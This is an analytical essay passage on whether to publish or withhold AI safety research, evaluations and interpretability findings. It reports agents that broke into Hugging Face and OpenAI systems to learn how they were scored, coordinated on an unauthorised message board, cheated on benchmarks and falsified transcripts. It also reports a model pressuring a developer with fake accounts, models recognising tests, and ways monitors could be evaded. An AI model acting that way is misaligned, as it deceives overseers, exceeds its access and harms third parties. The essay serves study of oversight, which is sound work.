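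The examples are weaker evidence that alignment research caused the censorship. Keyword filters are much older than chatbots, and Musk's company needed no new research to edit Grok's instructions. Some Western models also avoid sensitive topics when users write in simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to training text shaped by Chinese censorship, so nobody had to align those models to censor.

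### Whether restricting publication would stop a censor

Withholding alignment research would do little against large governments or leading developers, because they can hire researchers to develop the same methods. The basic training methods were also public before China issued its rules on generative AI in 2023. Withholding research now could affect only later improvements, such as filters that block a viewpoint more precisely.

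Smaller governments might depend more on published work than larger ones. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that countries including Vietnam, Belarus and Iran have intervened in AI models or tried to build their own to suit their politics. Keeping research secret could slow such efforts, but a government could instead adapt a model that already censors, or ban other models.

Restriction would also leave the best methods with the companies that might misuse them, and a government could still order those companies to use these methods. Ball and Hackemann instead recommend more openness. They want developers to disclose their alignment rules and methods, at least to independent auditors, and researchers to build tests for censorship that work without a developer's cooperation. They also want enough competing models to give users a choice, though this helps little in a country that bans foreign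 models.

Their paper won an award at a leading machine-learning conference, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), so the field has noticed the argument, but it is less clear that researchers have changed what they do. Ball and Hackemann complain that the same conference lets authors use a stock sentence about social impact when the implications of their work are well established.

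Censorship also complicates the case for reporting jailbreaks privately. Ball and Hackemann discuss, without endorsing it, the view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the software people use to get around internet blocks. If a researcher finds a way to make a censored model discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and reports it to the developer, the developer can block it. A system that automatically sent every jailbreak to every affected company would also let developers block such methods, unless someone first checked what each jailbreak revealed.

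Downloadable weights can make censorship easier to undo, but they can also make weapons easier to develop. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer political questions that the original avoided, and published the result. DeepSeek could not withdraw the weights Perplexity had used, just as a developer cannot withdraw a model that someone has retrained to help with an attack.

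## Sharing and withholding AI evaluations

An evaluation, or eval, is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. When researchers publish one, others can look for mistakes in it, repeat it on new models and compare the results. But publication can also make a test unreliable, because developers can train a model on the questions, or the model can recognise the test and behave differently. In a few fields, the questions themselves contain dangerous knowledge. Testers usually keep some or all of a test secret to avoid these problems, which works better against some of them than others.

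### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, which makes the model's score misleading. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's 1,000 problems without having seen them, but 200 of the problems were in its training data with their answers. If it has memorised those 200 answers, it will score about 68%.

Much contamination is accidental. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where people copy test questions into papers, forums and code repositories. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had got into the training data by mistake. It therefore left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

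Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by writing a new test that matches the old one. Researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Contamination had therefore distorted the rankings, but it did not explain the leading models' performance.

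Deliberate contamination is harder to prove, partly because a developer can pay people to write similar questions and train on those without copying anything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this complaint about alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Companies report their scores, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. This matters more for behaviour than for mathematics, because practising similar problems may have made a model better at mathematics, while a model that has practised looking trustworthy in test scenarios may act differently elsewhere.

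### Recognising the test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model would act the same way in ordinary use. Suppose a tester gives an agent a chance to read an executive's private email at a company with an obviously invented name. If the agent identifies the company as fictional and leaves the email unread, the tester learns little about what it would do in a real office.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have improved greatly since then.

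AI agents can also get clues from their surroundings that they are being tested. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on an agent it had put in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that knows AISI is running it has good reason to suspect a test, even if nobody has published the questions.

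During an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. Better training should also make the models safer in real use, whereas an improvement that came from recognising the test may disappear outside it. Repeating the test will become less informative, because future models may train on public accounts of the incident.

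Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations of the company's safety case, including the possibility that models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### Questions that contain dangerous knowledge

Testers need hard questions and correct answers to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. If the questions are about problems in a virus laboratory, the answer key is also a short guide to solving those problems.

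The WMDP benchmark (2024) is meant to test AI models for dangerous knowledge without revealing the most sensitive material. It has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which leave out that material and ask about related knowledge instead. The questions are public so that developers can measure this related knowledge in a model and try to remove it. This makes the test less direct, since a model can know the related facts without being able to help with a weapon.

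The makers of the Virology Capabilities Test describe its method and results publicly but give the full set of questions only to approved organisations.

There is less evidence for this danger than for the other two. No attack appears to have been publicly traced to a test's questions, and the 2025 randomised trial with novices did not show that even interactive help from AI models was enough for laboratory work. Cybersecurity tests are a more immediate worry. If a test uses flaws in real software, its solutions may include working exploits that anyone could run against an unpatched computer.

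### How the protections fail

Testers use four main protections, and none of them deals with all three problems.

| Protection | Against training on the test | Against recognition | Against dangerous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question set | Good, if the developer never gets the questions | Partial | Good, until a leak |
| Marker string | Only if developers look for it | Weak | None |
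| Published method, withheld questions | Partial | Weak | Good, if the method is harmless |
| Vetted access | Depends on the recipients | Partial | Good, until a leak |

A question set withheld from the public may still be available to the developer whose model is being tested. The research group Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from the public. In January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced a record score on the test, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had paid for it, had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI kept a smaller set from OpenAI to check such scores.

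Testers also reveal questions by using them. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there and trust the company not to keep them. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, therefore uses one hidden set of questions for these models and another that never leaves its control.

A marker string is a long random code that a test's makers put in its files so that developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. BIG-bench had one, but parts of the benchmark still got into GPT-4's training data. Markers fail when somebody copies the questions without the code, or when a developer doesn't filter for it. They also give no protection against a dishonest developer, who could search for the code to find the test.

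Publishing the method while withholding the questions lets readers judge how the testers wrote and scored the questions. But developers can use the same method to write practice questions. Readers also can't check the withheld questions for errors, and a test with many broken questions gives misleading results even if its makers describe it well.

Vetted access has the same weaknesses as it does for pathogen data. Any recipient could leak the questions, and scientists the owners haven't approved can't check the results.

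### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

These protections are all meant mainly to keep tests hidden from developers and the public. In July 2026, evaluators also had to worry about the agents being tested.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specific software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The initial explanation, reported by The Decoder, was that they did so to steal the benchmark's solutions.

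An outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

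The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they got each flag and disqualify cheaters. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Publishing the scoring method thus helped agents plan how to defeat it, but keeping the version in use secret also gave them something to look for. Telling them exactly how OpenAI scored the test would have removed much of the reason for the break-in, but they could then have submitted flags they had not earned. A better answer is to keep the scorer where agents can't reach it and to remove broken tasks. ExploitGym accidentally included some tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the agents that started looking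 for a way to cheat were usually the ones given these tasks.

The finding about motive has limits. The investigators inferred it from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they say the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable. Also, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the message board.

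OpenAI disclosed at the Black Hat security conference in August that agents had later compromised its own infrastructure too. That compromise was outside the scope Wijk and colleagues had been given, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

Such behaviour occurs in more than one company's tests. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, and in October it described security changes to its tests and the work that remained. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, as a common problem in training and evaluations.

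### What reviewers saw and the public did not

The investigation also shows how much a company can control an outside review. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. To protect its intellectual property, it let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

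The outside testers still learned a great deal that they could not have learned without access from OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice after the first two-day visit and supplied more transcripts when they said the first set was incomplete. Their account of the agents' motive is more useful to other testers than the original story about stolen solutions, because it points to a different weakness.

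In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

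METR's reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a description of what a monitor missed could help a person or a model evade it. But a reader of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The public learned about the gap only because Anthropic did not use its power to veto or redact the review.

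METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information from rivals may slow a dangerous race and also protects Anthropic's lead, but neither reason is related to keeping a test valid.

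*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement left out the most important uncertainty, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

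In both cases the public version was more reassuring than the private one. Two cases from one company don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic gave reviewers more to compare than a company that allows no outside review. But this is the kind of error to expect when a developer decides what to reveal about itself.

### What AISI publishes about its cyber tests

AISI does not sell the models it tests, so its secrecy is easier to attribute to the tests themselves. It also publishes a lot, including the Inspect toolkit, dozens of complete evaluations, and SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a common type of sandbox.

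The list of releases does not include AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. AISI publishes descriptions and results for these. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest range, which AISI built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and without deliberately planting a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

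AISI also reported facts that weaken its main result. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no defenders were responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Readers can use these details to judge how far the result applies to a real company. They can't run the test themselves, so they have to rely on AISI's judgment of how secure the network was. AISI depends on developers for some of its access to models, which could make it reluctant to offend them, though it has published many unflattering results.

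The secrecy made the result more convincing, because a model can't memorise the layout of an unpublished network. But it did not keep the test difficult. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI tried them. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

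AISI still has reasons to withhold the network. It plans to test other companies' models, and publishing the network now would spoil the comparison. The models it has already tested also did original security research during the test, so a full record of their attacks might expose flaws in software that real organisations use. The first reason will hold until weaker models catch up, and the second until any such flaws are patched.

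### Secret tests or evidence that others can check

The best argument for keeping a test secret is that tests are expensive to build and easy to spoil. If a developer trains on a test once, even accidentally, later scores on it are suspect for every model built on the same data. Secrecy is less effective at stopping models from recognizing that they are being tested, because they can notice that a scenario is artificial without having read it before. It also doesn't help once a test has become too easy. As models improve faster, more tests will become too easy before contamination would have ruined them, which weakens the case for keeping old ones secret.

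The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't find mistakes or notice selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each get a score with some random error, the best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average, even if every test is honest. A reader who sees only that score can't correct for this.

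The case for secrecy is mostly about test questions and grading code, while METR's complaints were mostly about results and other evidence of risk. Publishing how often a monitor failed would not contaminate a test, so a developer can keep its questions private and still report every run, including the ones that went badly. Examples that would themselves help someone evade a safeguard are more difficult. For those, an outside reviewer needs permission to see the examples and to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

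Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a secret test's questions before testing can also make the test easier to check later. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the questions. When the test's makers retire it, they release the questions, and anyone can confirm that these are the originals. This would not suit questions about weapons, which may never be safe to publish.

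METR has obtained a weaker protection. Under its November terms with Anthropic, it could disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust. But companies still choose whether to grant access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of four companies, which METR did not design to hold them robustly to account.

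Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's case in its February 2026 report, for example, depended on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had already reached the top of most available tests of autonomous research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Outsiders cannot repeat a survey of a company's staff the way they can repeat a benchmark when they have the questions.

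## Publishing interpretability findings

When a model can recognise a test, researchers can sometimes learn more through interpretability, which explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. Researchers then weakened the model's internal signal that it was in a test, and the rate rose to about 8%, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

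Interpretability researchers publish a great deal. Since 2023, some people who worry about powerful AI have argued that these researchers should eventually stop publishing. They usually fear that an ordinary AI company will use a safety paper to build a more powerful model before anyone knows how to control one.

### The argument for keeping findings private

One argument for restricting publication is that understanding how a model works helps people improve it, and that people who want more powerful models outnumber safety researchers and will use a published insight sooner. On this view, safety researchers should share their most useful insights only with people they trust.

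Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, thought that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI, and that secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected that researchers would probably stumble on major capability improvements before they understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, and that by then they would need to be working in private. He favoured a network of researchers from several organisations who would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to make AI more powerful. He also thought it much more important to keep direct research on capabilities private.

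A stricter view is that researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will help whom, so they should keep nearly all their ideas private, even if there is no trusted group to share them with. People who take this view accept that secrecy slows safety research, because they care more about keeping safety research ahead of capability research than about how fast either moves.

Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, would judge each project separately. They consider it safer to study what a model values than how it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its planning to improve it. Explanations that only humans can use are safer than those an AI system could use to improve itself. A close study of how one small model does arithmetic is unlikely to help anyone build a better product. They also cite an essay by Marius Hobbhahn and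 Lawrence Chan on choosing who should see a finding. Under this approach, researchers would first share a basic insight into how networks learn with a small group, but could immediately publish a way to detect one bad behaviour.

Both the network and the case-by-case approach depend on researchers noticing when a finding has become dangerous. A network of any size is also exposed to the unilateralist's curse.

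### Whether understanding a model improves it

The early evidence for the first premise was thin. Mckernon and Shovelain pointed to DeepMind's Chinchilla research, which worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing power and used the result to build a better one. But that research compared the performance of many models rather than looking inside them. They also quoted Hobbhahn and Chan's report that two papers on improving AI had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation. An induction head is a mechanism that lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Those papers might have appeared anyway, with a different motivation.

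Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since built a business partly on the first premise. Its *intentional design* sets out a long-term plan to use interpretability to shape what models learn in training, and gives reducing hallucinations, or false statements, as a very early example. The company also offers a machine-learning research agent for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Both suggest that Goodfire expects understanding to help developers, but neither measures how much it has helped. Reducing hallucinations would make a model both safer and more useful, so the work is hard to classify as safety or capabilities research.

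In one well-documented case the influence ran the other way, and engineering improvements made a network easier to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had contained almost no neurons (small computing units) that researchers could easily interpret. Engineers had since found better designs, which were meant to help deep networks learn and not to make them interpretable. When these were added, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The result still gives some support to the first premise, because if well-designed networks are easier to interpret, a developer could treat uninterpretable neurons as a sign of a design fault.

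The lack of gains traced to interpretability papers is weak evidence that there were none, because a company that improved a model this way could keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did about how it made GPT-4. But Anthropic and Goodfire keep publishing such papers, which is some evidence that the papers don't give rivals a large advantage, since a company that thought they did would have a commercial reason to withhold them. The two companies may, though, be publishing only the findings that matter least to rivals.

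Two leading teams have also moved away from pursuing the deep understanding that worried Soares. Nanda and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems it could help solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. If that optimism is justified, researchers may reach the point at which Soares wanted them to go private sooner than the two teams' experience suggests.

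### Who uses a published method first

The second premise is about speed. A method that Anthropic published in July 2026 shows how fast outsiders can work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including ones that never appear in its answer. The method estimates how a small change to the numbers in one layer would affect the final layer, and averages this effect over many texts. Researchers can then see which words a given internal state pushes the model towards.

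By early September, Makwana (2026, *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*) had run the method in reverse on a laptop, starting from words and calculating how to push a small model towards them. This worked for simple behaviour, such as writing in capital letters, but was unreliable for anything complex. Elie (*J-space, open models*), a self-described non-expert, let an AI agent run six experiments on downloadable models almost unaided, and would never have had time to do them alone. Someone else posted an improved lens on the forum LessWrong. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) built that improvement into a new version for Anthropic and released the code.

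The company had therefore adopted an outside idea in its own tool within about three months, which supports the reply that secrecy would shut out useful newcomers. This doesn't settle whether safety researchers or capability developers are faster, because a company that used the lens to build a stronger model would have little reason to announce it. Cheap AI agents may favour the companies, which have the most computing power to run them.

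Secrecy would also do little to stop the company that made a discovery from using it. If Anthropic had withheld the Jacobian lens, rivals and outside safety researchers would have had no access to it, but Anthropic, a leading developer of powerful models, could still have used it. For Soares's network to work as intended, members at such companies would have to keep findings from their own employers, who pay for the research and would normally own the results.

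Mckernon and Shovelain accept that commercial teams might do the same work more recklessly if safety-minded researchers left the field. They suspect the loss would be small, because commercial researchers already greatly outnumber safety-minded ones.

### What outside checking has found

A commenter on Soares's essay argued that Soares underestimated the downsides of secrecy by treating interpretability as a search for a few big insights. Much of the field consists of software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and change it. The commenter would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

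The dispute over neurons in late 2026 illustrates what outsiders contribute. Researchers had long thought that single neurons were a poor guide to a language model because each mixed unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the downloadable model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In one test, they switched off all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

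Eighteen days later, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that these figures came from a single model, and ran a similar test on 23 models. When the error was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models needed more neurons for each word or part of a word, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A neuron-by-neuron explanation of a large model therefore has to cover more neurons. This doesn't refute the 90% estimate, since a model can use many neurons that each have one job.

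Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a training programme at Anthropic, supported part of Goodfire's case with a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it active. One neuron pushed the model towards the word "John" in response to both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the fourth Gospel. Judged by those inputs alone, the neuron would seem to represent two unrelated concepts. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

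Outsiders have also tested a tool that Anthropic uses in its own safety work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal state in words, and a second to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, but it doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to check their main examples by other means.

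Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write passages that produce a given internal state. Anyone with the original model can check a passage by running it through and seeing whether the state appears. On a downloadable Qwen model, Feng's method reproduced internal states better than Anthropic's, though the two were about equally good at identifying the concept behind a deliberate change to the model.

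Outsiders can't check everything, even when papers are open. All these tests used downloadable models, and in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with secret designs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. This would be a partial remedy because it would allow checking without publication, but METR's experience of redaction suggests that readers might not learn everything the evaluators found.

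### Safeguards and monitors

Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Developers need to know this before they release a model's weights.

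Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which is public in full, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and simple detectors that can pick it up while a model is working. If a developer builds such a detector and penalises its model during training whenever the detector goes off, the model may learn not to cheat. It may also learn to cheat in ways the detector misses, and then the lack of an alert would not be evidence that the model isn't cheating.

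Publication makes it easier for other developers to repeat this mistake, but it doesn't necessarily give them a working detector. Models represent information differently, so a developer usually has to train a detector for its own model. Researchers can therefore publish the method and keep the finished detector private, in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle. This offers less protection if a developer can learn from the method which behaviour to train away.

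Models may also learn about monitors by reading, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face learned about their scorer. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's finding that these agents researched how to alter or delete the transcripts of their work. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated had some successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

Altering a file is probably much easier for a model than controlling its own internal activity. But Gurnee and colleagues report that language models can modulate some of their internal representations, so a model that knew about a monitor might be able to influence what the monitor detects. The break-in doesn't show how well this would work. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports and found no mention of interpretability in either. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are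 poorly understood.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity are also becoming more important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If companies can learn less from what a model writes, they will depend more on these monitors, and a spoiled one will be a greater loss. They will also have a greater need for outsiders who can find a monitor's blind spots before a model does.

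### Practice in late 2026

So far, neither worry has visibly closed the field.

| 2026 | Work | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| May | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Anthropic | Paper, training code and trained versions for downloadable models |
| July | Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic | Paper describing the Jacobian lens |
| September | Goodfire on reward hacking | Full paper |
| October | Ayonrinde and Lindsey, Anthropic | Code, trained lenses and an online demonstration |
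| November | Tigges and colleagues, Goodfire | Paper and a searchable atlas of neurons |
| November | Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic's training programme | Two detailed reports on neurons |

Commercial interest is one reason for this openness. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its papers also advertise its products, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for safety research. But the norm of openness also seems intact. inneratom-ai and testingthewaters questioned what Goodfire's evidence showed but did not blame the company for publishing it.

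Operational use could make developers less open about interpretability tools. On 3 December Lindsey wrote that tools for translating internal activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic therefore has a practical reason to hide how these tools work, which it didn't have when they were only research.

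No public evidence shows that it has done so. Anthropic used Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The company then published the method, the code and some of these findings. But an audit before release is less exposed to exploitation than a monitor that runs every day, so this precedent may not extend to monitors. The December statement is also only two days old, and a decision to withhold a paper would leave no public trace.
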